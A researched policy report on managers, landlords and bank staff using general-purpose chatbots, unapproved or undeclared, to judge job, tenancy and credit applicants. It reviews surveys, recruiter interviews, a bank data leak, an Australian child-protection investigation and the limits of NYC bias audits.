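# Testing general-purpose AI models for hiring, tenancy and credit decisions nobody assigned to them

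## How a chatbot ends up judging applicants

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and has no single assigned use. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most people use them through a chatbot. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "general-purpose AI" in much the same sense, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. People ask chatbots to draft letters, fix spreadsheets and explain contracts. Some people, though it is hard to say how many, also ask them which applicant should get a job, a flat or a loan. These are consequential decisions, meaning they give or deny a person something important.

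In an invented example, a warehouse manager at a firm of sixty people needs a dispatch coordinator. The firm has no screening software, and its one HR officer mostly handles payroll. Twelve CVs arrive by email. The manager pastes them and the job advert into a chatbot on her own account and asks for the best four, with a line of reasons for each. She glances over the four CVs it picks, sees nothing odd and invites those applicants to interview. The other eight get a standard rejection email.

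The table follows what everyone else knows as this happens. "Employer" here means the owner and the HR officer.

| Step | Developer | Employer | The eight rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve CVs arrive | Nothing | A vacancy is open and people are applying | They have applied, and probably expect a person to read the CV |
| The manager pastes in the CVs and asks for four | Its servers receive the text, though no member of staff need ever read it | Nothing | Nothing |
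| The chatbot lists four | Its servers produce the list; whether the vacancy is real, or the manager will follow the list, is unknown | Nothing | Nothing |
| The manager invites the four | Nothing, unless she mentions it in the chat | Four interviews appear in the calendar | Nothing yet |
| Eight rejections go out and one of the four starts work | Nothing | A new colleague, after what looks like ordinary hiring | The outcome, with no method and no reason |

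Only the manager could connect the question to its result. The developer, the company that trains the model and releases it or offers it as a service, receives the question but never learns the result, which reaches the employer without the question. Even the manager cannot say why CV 9 missed the list, because the reply gives reasons only for the four successful candidates. Those reasons are also generated text and may not match whatever in the CVs produced the selection.

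A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer, a landlord or a bank. The firm has arguably become one without knowing it. The manager made an undeclared use of the model, also called shadow use, which means using a model in a consequential decision when neither its developer nor the user's organisation has designated, approved or recorded that use. The term does not imply bad faith, since the manager may never have thought there was anything to declare.

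Buyers of screening software know what the product is for and which company to question about it. The tenant-checking tools in RICS's *Tenant Application Screening*, for instance, return a risk score or a traffic-light rating, and the recruitment platforms in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* show an algorithm's assessment by default. Nobody assigned the manager's chatbot to screen applicants, so nobody chose its criteria, set a pass mark or tested it on applicants for dispatch coordinator before it sorted twelve of them.

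### Three routes

The warehouse manager is an employee acting without her employer's knowledge. The usual motive is convenience. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026), Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of McGill University's management faculty, says that staff may know the company's approved tool is safer for data and still find the public chatbot easier and faster. She adds that IT departments usually approve the tools, with security in mind, and cannot always anticipate what other staff need. Providing an approved tool therefore doesn't end the practice. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study covering 27 organisations, describes informal chatbot use continuing alongside approved tools, particularly where users thought those tools lacked something.

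Employers can also unintentionally encourage managers to use chatbots to judge applicants. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI, and several described pressure from above to use it more. One said that using AI to be more productive would be a company-wide goal for the coming year. Because such a goal doesn't specify tasks, a manager who pastes twelve CVs into a chatbot could reasonably think she is doing what the company wants, while the company doesn't know she is using it for hiring. The law firm Proskauer warns that managers' use of AI in personnel decisions may go further than employers realise, and advises employers to permit only "approved uses that are clearly defined".

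A small landlord can use a chatbot to choose tenants without hiding it from an employer. Suppose a man who lets out three flats gets twelve enquiries for one of them, and pastes the messages, incomes and references into a chatbot to find the safest tenant. No company policy stops him, because he is the only person who could write one. Larger landlords with employees and lawyers can set a policy. The Habitat Group, which publishes guidance for landlords, offers a model policy that bars employees from using chatbots for tenant selection until the company's lawyers have vetted the tools. The same gap exists in a café or a two-person building firm, where the owner hires, approves software and keeps any records.

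The remaining route is through an office assistant that the employer approved for another purpose. A bank might license one for letters and meeting notes, and a loan officer might then ask it to summarize a stack of credit applications. The assistant then plays a part in lending without the bank's knowledge.

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, shows how short the distance is. In a training module for HR staff, Microsoft calls it a "writing assistant" and lists, among the skills the module teaches, ranking candidates and recommending one. Microsoft's *Exercise* walks the learner through it, with four CVs for a job as an animation designer:

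1. Copilot takes only three files per request, so the learner attaches the job description and two of the CVs and asks for a ranking.
2. The learner generates a second draft even if the first looks fine, and keeps whichever she prefers.
3. She then attaches that report and the other two CVs, and asks for a ranking of all four.

The third step leaves no room for the job description. The model compares two full CVs with a report about the other two people, and it has only those job requirements that the first report happened to repeat. The exercise has the learner accept the result. A manager with twelve CVs and the same file limit would have to chain several more rounds.

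The word "undeclared" fits Copilot awkwardly, because Microsoft has publicly shown people how to rank candidates with it. (Whether that makes ranking part of the product's intended purpose is a legal question.) The use is still undeclared on the employer's side if the firm approved Copilot for correspondence and nobody recorded its use in hiring. An assistant whose supplier never mentions selecting people would fully meet the definition.

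### How much of the decision the model makes

The warehouse manager explicitly asked for a shortlist, but the model could have influenced the result even if she had asked for much less. Its influence increases as the task moves from tidying text to summarising, scoring, ranking and deciding.

Tidying is the mildest case. Suppose she asks only for the twelve CVs in one layout with the spelling corrected, and then reads them all herself. CV 2, whose author can't spell, now looks as careful as CV 3. That could matter if the job involves writing delivery notes, but she still has nearly everything the applicants wrote. Heavier editing is riskier. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues about coworkers who use AI to make candidates' CVs more presentable, and then find that the person at the interview doesn't match the CV.

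Summarising can settle the outcome, though it too sounds like clerical work. Suppose the twelve CVs run to 800 words each and the manager asks the chatbot for sixty words on each person. She then reads 720 words instead of 9,600. The chatbot has left out more than nine-tenths of the material, and she can't tell from the summaries what is missing.

CV 9 belongs to someone with nine years in warehouses, two of them as acting head of a dispatch desk, then fourteen months away caring for a parent, and now a part-time job. Here are two summaries of that person:

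- Nine years of warehouse experience, including two running a dispatch desk as acting head. Currently working part-time.
- Experienced warehouse worker, currently part-time, with a recent fourteen-month break in employment.

Both summaries are accurate. The manager wants somebody who has run a dispatch desk, so the first summary probably leads to an interview and the second probably doesn't. The chatbot hasn't scored or recommended anyone. If asked, the manager will say, and believe, that she chose the four herself.

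There is some evidence that this sort of difference in wording sways hiring professionals. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), hiring experts saw pairs of model-written summaries of the same candidate, without the CV, and generally preferred one summary to the other. They weren't choosing among different applicants, though, so the experiment leaves open how often wording would change a shortlist.

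A chatbot can judge applicants through the facts it selects for a summary, and also by evaluating them directly. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) separates the factual sentences of a CV summary from the evaluative one, which explains how the person's experience fits the job. A manager who asks for "a quick summary of each" may well get both kinds, including a judgement she didn't request, such as "a strong match for this role", at the end.

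The summary can also reach someone who never opens the original. Microsoft's *Using Copilot for candidate search* suggests having Copilot put the candidates into a table of pros and cons and then draft an email to the hiring manager that includes the table. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues also passes AI summaries of job interviews to the hiring manager. The full transcripts are available, but the recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to check them.

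A model can have this kind of influence before any CV arrives. Several of the 22 recruiters had AI write the job description, the interview questions or the scoring rubric. A recruitment director recalled a team that used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it, didn't notice that item seven did not belong there, and so ranked the candidates in the wrong order. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" for this reason. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their decisions. Many of them used AI with their employers' approval, and some used specialised recruiting products, so the interviews are better evidence of how the influence works than of how people conceal it.

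Scoring replaces the description with a number. The manager asks how well each CV matches the advert and gets 84% for CV 3 and 71% for CV 9. A junior recruiter in the same interviews prompts ChatGPT for this kind of percentage and called it "a helpful tip". But managers may come to use the percentage to decide which applicants to consider. If this manager reads only the CVs above 75%, they will not read CV 9. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites an experiment with simulated screening reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying records often held important context, such as a court's dismissal of an eviction case. A chatbot's percentage has less basis than a screening product's score, but it looks much the same on the screen.

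A score can leave all twelve applicants above the line, but a ranking makes them compete. If there are four interview slots, the applicant in fourth place gets an interview and the one in fifth doesn't, however small the gap between them. A ranking can also work in an applicant's favour. A chief executive who said of reading CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that," told Surati and colleagues that she had not wanted to hire a particular applicant because someone on her team already knew the person. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, the take-home assessments went well, and she was hired. The chief executive took this as a sign that ChatGPT was "not biased", and it shows at least that the list changed her mind.

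At the far end, nobody examines the model's output before it takes effect, so the model makes the decision. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the output before it affects anyone. The warehouse manager reviewed only the four CVs on the list, so for the other eight applicants the chatbot's answer was the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out that a screening system can influence which applications get attention even when recruiters keep formal authority over hiring. One recruiter, whose AI agent screens CVs, told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" move the agent's picks on to interview. She still felt in control, since she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it.

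### Agents that sort without a new request

In all these versions the manager types a request and waits for a reply, but she no longer needs to do that for each batch of applicants. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta has a rival called Muse. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a user can give a dot a standing assignment and it keeps working after she closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots can take on "ongoing responsibilities" and are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

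Suppose the manager connects her work email in March and tells the agent to watch for job applications and put the promising ones in a folder. By June the firm is hiring a driver, and the agent is still acting on that one request, sorting applications by whatever it took "promising" to mean in March. She doesn't read the applications left outside the folder. She has never pasted a batch of CVs into a prompt or sat down to decide whom to reject.

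A chatbot can end up judging applicants through ordinary office automation. The Rundown AI's *Automate Your Gmail With Google Workspace Studio (Free Tool)* explains how to have Google's Gemini label incoming mail by category, and suggests job applications as one possible label. That label only gathers the applications in one place, but a user could ask for "strong" and "weak" labels with a few more words. Albert's *How Anthropic's business development team uses Claude to run inbound and outbound* describes how Anthropic runs part of its sales inbox using scheduled tasks. The agent drafts replies for a person to review and customise before sending. A hiring inbox could work the same way, but the reviewer would then be checking the wording of each reply, and would catch a bad rejection only by going back to the CV.

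It is uncertain whether managers already hand their applicants to agents like this. The people interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* reported no unapproved agents, only chatbot conversations in which a person acted on the replies. But that study dates from June 2026, three months before OpenAI launched Dots, and it looked at critical infrastructure, so a sixty-person firm's hiring inbox would not have come up.

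## What is known about undeclared use

Nobody seems to have counted how often managers, landlords or loan officers use a chatbot to judge people without telling anyone. The closest is a 2025 survey of American managers, which covers their existing staff, not job applicants. The evidence on credit consists of interviews with bankers and one reported data leak, and there is little on tenancy besides advice. The best account of a single undeclared use comes from a child protection office in Australia, where a regulator investigated it.

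### Hiring and staff management

Resume Builder, a website that helps people write CVs, commissioned the survey of managers, and the polling platform Pollfish ran it online in late June 2025. The 1,342 respondents were full-time US managers with direct reports. They had to be at least 25, have a household income of $75,000 or more, hold at least an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) and work at a company with more than 11 employees.

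About 65% said they use AI tools at work, and 94% of those said they use them to make decisions about the people who report to them. Multiplying the two gives 61% of all the managers, or roughly 820 people. The much-quoted shares for particular decisions apply to those 820, so they shrink when the base is everyone surveyed:

| Decision | Share of managers who use AI for decisions about staff | Share of all managers surveyed |
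|---|---|---|
| Raises | 78% | 48% |
| Promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Dismissals | 64% | 39% |

Resume Builder itself mixes up the groups its percentages refer to. It claims in one heading that a quarter of managers replaced a direct report with AI. By its own figures, 46% of the managers who use AI on their teams had to assess whether AI could replace someone, and 43% of those managers then made the replacement. That is at most 20% of managers who use AI on their teams, and about 12% of everyone surveyed. The quarter in the heading matches only the share who concluded that AI could do the job.

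The survey is relevant here because nearly all the managers mainly used general-purpose products. When asked which tool they rely on most, 53% named ChatGPT, 29% Microsoft's Copilot, 16% Google's Gemini and only 3% anything else.

The most alarming result is that 5% let AI make decisions without human input "all the time" and another 16% do so often. Together, these groups are about 13% of all the managers surveyed. But nearly all the managers also said they would step in if they disagreed with an AI recommendation, which is hard to do without reading it. Some of those who reported decisions without human input may have meant something looser, such as usually accepting what the chatbot suggests.

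Resume Builder does not report how many of the managers had approval to use AI for a particular decision, or had told anyone about it, so the undeclared part of the 61% could be small or could be most of it. A majority of the managers said their company encourages them to use AI in managing people. Some of those companies may have approved exactly what the managers were doing, while others may have encouraged AI in general without knowing that a manager was using it to choose whom to lay off. Proskauer takes the encouragement as a sign that employers may not understand the risks.

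"Use" is just as ambiguous. The same managers use AI to create training materials (97%), build development plans (94%), assess performance (91%) and draft improvement plans for struggling staff (88%). A manager who has ChatGPT polish the letter announcing a raise could reasonably tick "raises". Resume Builder writes that managers use AI to "determine" raises and promotions, but its write-up doesn't include the survey questions, so "determine" may be the company's own word. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* points out that managers could be asking "Who should I lay off next?" or organising data for performance reviews.

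The survey also didn't measure whether using AI changed the outcomes. A manager who decides to promote someone and then asks Copilot whether that is a good idea counts the same as one who asks Copilot to pick from five candidates and promotes the one it names. In the survey, 71% believed that AI can make fair and unbiased decisions about employees, but nobody compared that opinion with actual decisions.

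The sample may also not represent American managers as a whole. Resume Builder lists its eligibility criteria but mentions no weighting to correct for this, and people who like AI may have been more likely to finish a survey about it. The survey is decent evidence that many managers use general-purpose chatbots in decisions about their staff, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

It has nothing on job applicants. The recruiter interviews by Surati and colleagues are still the better evidence on them. The interviews show that some people have chatbots score or shortlist applicants, but not what share of hiring this affects.

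### Hidden AI use at work in general

Several surveys published in 2026 asked more broadly whether employees use AI tools that their employer hasn't provided or approved. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) and *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) collect most of them. Nearly all the surveys' sponsors have a commercial interest in the findings, because they sell something to employers worried about unapproved AI use.

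| Sponsor | What it sells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Now | Career services | 76% of 1,020 employees used AI tools they had found themselves |
| Okta | Identity and access software | 52% of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved |
| PagerDuty | Software for handling IT failures | 43% of office professionals had put work correspondence into public AI tools, and about a third had shared customer or financial data |
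| Teramind | Software for monitoring employees | 62% of Gen Z employees admit to hiding their AI use at work |
| BlackFog | Software against data theft | 58% of employees who use unapproved AI tools rely on free versions |

*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. This figure apparently also comes from PagerDuty.

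Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Human Resources Director describes Teramind's study as a survey of 300 corporate security leaders, who couldn't report what young employees admit to hiding. The 62% must therefore come from another group, which the article doesn't describe. Resume Now's figure counts people who used tools they found themselves, which isn't necessarily against the rules, and 52% of its respondents said their employer supplies either no AI tools or only free public ones.

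Better evidence comes from a study that Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of Melbourne Business School led with the consultancy KPMG. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers. The researchers report in Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work and that almost half admit to doing so inappropriately. In the Australian results (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), 44% had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines, and 57% had relied on its output at work without evaluating its accuracy. The sample is far larger than any of the software companies', and respondents were describing their own conduct, but KPMG also has a commercial interest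 in AI and the data are nearly two years old.

Other research suggests that employers would have trouble noticing undeclared use. McKinsey found that senior executives thought 4% of their employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees said they did. A study from the Paris business school HEC examined how 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm judged work done with ChatGPT. The managers rated the work more highly when they didn't know ChatGPT had been used, which gives staff a good reason not to disclose it. They generally couldn't tell when someone had used it, and about 44% suspected it where nobody had.

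HR departments are often not involved in their organisation's AI strategy, though they might be expected to notice when a chatbot is used in hiring. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, found in 2026 that 52% of organisations don't involve HR directly or collaboratively in their overall AI strategy. Among HR professionals in states with laws on AI in employment, 57% didn't know the laws existed.

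All this makes it plausible that some managers hide their use of AI in decisions about people, but it doesn't establish that they do. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 52 use an AI tool the company hasn't approved, and only six ever hire anybody. The survey result would be 52% whether those 52 only use the tool to fix the tone of their emails or include all six who hire, pasting in every CV they receive. Okta's security manager for AI says some workers had put employee data into outside systems. This is more relevant, but employee data includes things like holiday rotas, so it doesn't show that anyone used AI to make decisions about people.

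These surveys can also miss undeclared decisions. A loan officer who ranks applicants with the bank's licensed assistant would truthfully answer that she uses only approved tools. To detect this, researchers would have to ask what she uses the assistant for, or look at the conversation logs that developers study for their own purposes.

### Credit

Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had barred employees from using it, according to American Banker's *Banks navigate workers' use of ChatGPT, set AI policies*. By 2025 most banks had replaced such bans with policies that let employees use public chatbots but not enter customer data into them.

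Bank staff apparently use AI tools whatever the policy. In American Banker's *Rise of 'shadow AI' presents dilemmas for tech leaders*, Gilles Ubaghs, an analyst at the research firm Datos Insights, says bankers tell him that staff use these tools "all the time", even at very large banks that have locked down their systems. If the bank's network blocks a chatbot, people open it on their own phones. Ubaghs lists finding documents, drafting emails and summarising customer calls as common uses, and says marketing and product teams use the tools most.

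This evidence is second-hand and doesn't include any credit decisions. A summary of a CV can determine who gets an interview, and a summary of a customer's call about a loan could similarly influence a credit decision, though Ubaghs doesn't report any instance of this.

The best-documented incident at a bank involved exposed customer data. On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, based in Pennsylvania, found that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, told the US securities regulator in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that the exposed information included names, social security numbers and dates of birth. The law firm WSGR calls this the first such filing to result from unauthorised AI use rather than an outside attack. Pape (2026) reports in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* that an employee had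 uploaded the data. By the bank's account, it contacted the vendor early enough to keep the customers' details out of any model's training.

CB Financial Services didn't say what the employee used the application for, or mention any lending decision. Names, social security numbers and dates of birth appear on loan applications, but also on many other bank records. WSGR guesses that the employee was trying to work more efficiently, but that doesn't identify the task.

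The incident became public because US rules require listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They judge this by factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data. If a loan officer removed the names and asked a chatbot which of twelve applicants looked safest, there might be no leak to disclose, even though the chatbot had helped to refuse somebody a loan.

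There is even less evidence about mortgage lending. National Mortgage Professional's *The GLBA Compliance Gap Your AI Deployment Just Opened* warns that loan officers, processors and underwriters are pasting borrowers' information into consumer AI tools, and calls this the most common example of shadow AI in the business. However, the claim is an illustration in an article about data protection, not a count. The Lenders Compliance Group (2025) gives mortgage companies a similar warning, and its examples are ordinary office tasks such as summarising documents and drafting emails. Raymond Grewe, a branch manager near Baltimore, is one of the few mortgage professionals to describe their own habits on the record. He says in National Mortgage News' *Lenders dabble with ChatGPT as FTC begins OpenAI investigation* that he has used ChatGPT to script messages, but not for many mortgage functions.

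Some lending through ChatGPT is done openly. The mortgage company Better offers lenders an underwriting app that runs inside ChatGPT, with "Can you underwrite this loan?" as a sample question, according to deBanked's *Fintech Mortgage Lending Platform Integrates With ChatGPT*. A loan officer could type the same question whether she is using a product her bank has bought or improvising.

Banks can also use AI without knowing it, even when employees follow the rules. Chris Nichols, a director at SouthState Bank in Florida, told American Banker that suppliers now build AI into existing software, sometimes without telling the customer. He was particularly concerned about credit underwriting, where the bank wants to know exactly what the AI is doing but has difficulty finding out.

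### Tenancy

There seems to be no published case, complaint or landlord survey about undeclared chatbot use in choosing tenants, only advice. The Habitat Group offers a model rule against choosing tenants with chatbots, warning that their data and algorithms may contain hidden biases. RICS, the surveyors' professional body, warns that an AI tool could mark down applicants who have rented in poorer postcodes even if their finances are stable. The model rule suggests that somebody thought the practice likely enough to forbid, but it doesn't show that the practice occurs, because lawyers also draft rules against things that have never happened.

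The harms that campaigners and courts have dealt with involve products sold for screening. *AI + Tenant Screening*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, covers systems that run criminal background checks, assess eviction histories and pull credit scores. The SafeRent lawsuit (Fortune, 2024) was about a company that scores applicants for landlords.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that landlords don't do this, because hardly anyone is in a position to find out. Workplace surveys don't cover small landlords who work for themselves. Resume Builder excluded anyone at a company with 11 employees or fewer, and a question about tools "your employer hasn't approved" doesn't apply to someone without an employer. These landlords also have no IT department that could check their browsing history. Rejected applicants will probably hear that the flat has gone to someone else, which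 gives them no grounds for complaint.

### The child protection case in Victoria

One undeclared use did get a full official investigation, in child protection, where the stakes are higher than in hiring or tenancy. In December 2023 the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing in the Australian state of Victoria told the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. Such a report assesses the risks to a child and the parents' capacity to care for the child, and the court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and what order to make. The law firm Corrs' *GenAI in the workplace* describes the investigation's findings as the first by an Australian privacy commissioner on an employee's use of generative AI.

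The parents in the case faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. According to OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the draft included an allegation that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later described the doll as a strength of the family because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". OVIC concluded that the text played down the danger to the child.

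The worker's team manager read the report and signed it off before it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the odd language and poor risk assessment and suspected the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. Neither the court nor the child protection service changed its decision about the child because of the errors.

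The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but denied entering personal information. OVIC decided on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. Neither OVIC nor the department could check, because an employer's logs record a visit to the ChatGPT website but not what the employee typed or got back. The department hadn't known about the worker's use of ChatGPT, but colleagues had known for three or four months and had watched demonstrations of it.

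To find out how far the practice went, the department's senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, such as American spelling, strange terminology and gushing praise for parents. That count is not a reliable measure of use, because the reviewers often couldn't tell ChatGPT from the unit's own poor practice and sometimes disagreed about the same document. They thought none of the other cases had the same potential to distort a risk assessment, and OVIC agreed after looking at nine samples.

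Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed all of them to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten replied, with examples such as translation, essay writing and an Outlook macro. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles and ordered it to block ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

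This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because investigators had the document, the worker's admission and the colleagues' accounts. It shows that an employee's undeclared use can put a badly wrong judgement, signed by a manager, before a court. It can't show how often hiring managers or loan officers do something comparable.

The way this case was discovered also suggests that others will be hard to find. The lawyer had several pages of prose to read, and the prose contradicted itself. A shortlist of four names would not contain clues such as American spelling or a misdescribed doll. The formal investigation concerned privacy, much as Community Bank's disclosure concerned cybersecurity. In both cases, an official process existed for data that had gone to the wrong place, and what the AI had contributed to a decision was considered only secondarily or not at all.

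### The evidence by sector

| Sector | Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff management | Managers use general-purpose chatbots in decisions about raises, promotions and dismissals | Resume Builder's survey of 1,342 US managers | Moderate that it is common; weak on the exact shares |
| Staff management | They do so without their employer's knowledge | Surveys of hidden AI use in general | Weak; many of the managers said their company encourages it |
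| Hiring | Recruiters and executives have chatbots score or shortlist applicants | Interviews by Surati and colleagues with 22 US recruiters | Good that it happens; none on how often, and many had approval |
| Credit | Bank staff use public chatbots in ways their employer hasn't approved | CB Financial Services' filing and an analyst's account in American Banker | Good for one incident; moderate for the wider habit |
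| Credit | Chatbots influence who gets a loan without the lender's knowledge | Warnings in the mortgage trade press | Very weak; no documented case |
| Tenancy | Landlords choose tenants with chatbots | Advice from The Habitat Group and RICS | No direct evidence, and little sign that anyone has looked |
| Child protection | A worker's undeclared use distorted a report to a court | OVIC's investigation | Strong for this case; uncertain for the 100 others with signs of ChatGPT |

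## Why testing for a declared use misses these decisions

Use-based testing has six steps: declare the use, list the harms it could cause, choose data representative of that use, set a measure and a pass mark for it, run the test, and approve the tool with conditions. If the warehouse manager's firm bought a screening product for its dispatch vacancies, it could follow all six steps. But the firm can't start testing her chatbot, because it doesn't know there is anything to test.

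A buyer compares products and can ask for test results before signing a contract. The manager opened a chatbot she already had, so nobody had an occasion to ask for them.

A tester has to know the decision to list its possible harms. For a dispatch job, one worry is that counting a career break like the one on CV 9 against applicants would disadvantage carers, and so perhaps women. A loan officer's chatbot raises different worries, such as how it treats irregular income. A tester who knows only that the model is general-purpose has no obvious point at which to stop listing harms.

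Representative data means CVs like those the firm receives. Applicants for a warehouse office job differ from applicants for a post in animation in their qualifications and in how they describe them. Nobody outside the firm knows what its applicant pool looks like.

A fairness test's measure and pass mark depend on the selection criteria. Suppose a tool favours applicants with a forklift licence and therefore picks fewer women. Whether that is unfair depends largely on whether the job involves driving a forklift, but the manager's only criterion was "the best four". For this reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids fixed outcomes such as a rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Developers can't foresee many of the uses, so the paper recommends that they provide information others can act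 on once the context is known.

Testers need the prompt and the model version to run the test. A screening product can send the model the same instructions every time, but the manager writes her own, and asking for "the four safest" might produce a different list from asking for "the four best". The model also changes. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on its tests of that model, on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A firm that tested the newest model in October would have had to test again within weeks.

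Approval might come with conditions: use the tool only for dispatch jobs, have a person read every rejected CV, and check the results after a year. That check needs a record of whom the tool selected and rejected, but the manager's firm has no record that a tool was used.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires use-based testing by law. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

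NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out which tools count. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also give that output a decisive role, in one of three ways:

- relying on it alone;
- weighing it more heavily than any other criterion;
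- using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Screening at an early stage counts, even if a person makes the final choice.

If the dispatch job were at an office in New York City, the manager's chat would probably meet this definition. A list of four names is a recommendation, and she relied only on that list when she rejected the other eight applicants. It would be less clear whether the definition applied if she had asked for sixty-word summaries instead. The rule excludes tools that only transcribe or translate. A prose summary is neither a transcript nor a translation, but it isn't clearly a score or a ranking either. A summary could therefore determine who gets an interview without bringing the chatbot under the law.

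In practice, the law relies on the employer to come forward. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) makes the employer, not the vendor that created the tool, responsible for the audit. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. The owner of the manager's firm can't do any of this for a tool they have never heard of.

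Even employers that know about their tools have a lot of room to decide whether the law applies. So the absence of a published audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) write in *Auditing the Audits*, summarising *Null Compliance* (2024). They spent over a year searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

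#### The data and the ratio

An audit normally uses historical records of how the tool treated real candidates, together with their sex and race or ethnicity. Auditors are not allowed to guess these from names. Several employers can pool their records. If there is still too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city sets no requirements for how to make test data.

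The auditor then computes an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The rates are 48.0% and 47.0%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Asian women.

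US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Missing data can make the ratio unreliable. The city's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. To calculate how far such people could change a result, Gerchick and colleagues assume that they all belong to one group. If all 250 were women whom the tool had rejected, it would have selected 555 of 1,431 women, or 38.8%, and the ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. That assumption is extreme, but missing data is common. Of the audits they found, 83% lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. The warehouse manager's firm probably has no such data for any of the twelve.

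The firm could get round this with test data if it knew about the chat. An auditor could write a few thousand CVs and run them through the chatbot with the manager's prompt. But the law's loose rules also allow much worse tests. One audit collected by Gerchick and colleagues used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

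The published audits have other gaps in common with the manager's case. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next. Companies had named these products and paid somebody to audit them, so declaring a use doesn't guarantee a good test.

#### Complaints about a tool nobody can name

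Enforcement has relied on complaints. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which someone rejected by the manager's chatbot couldn't provide.

A complaint might not have led to enforcement anyway. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state comptroller's auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools, but an inspector can only ask for a demonstration of a tool that somebody has identified.

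### Testing products from outside

Outsiders can test a hiring tool without the employer's help if they know which product to test. Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, this way in January and February 2026 and published the results in July.

The testers created ten identical listings for a technologist job and ten candidates with the same CV. Each candidate applied to one listing, as a real person would. All ten then applied to the first listing, to check whether duplicates affected the scores. The testers repeated this for a legal officer job. They also had ChatGPT write CVs using the language of the job description, and compared the scores of those CVs with the scores of the human-written ones.

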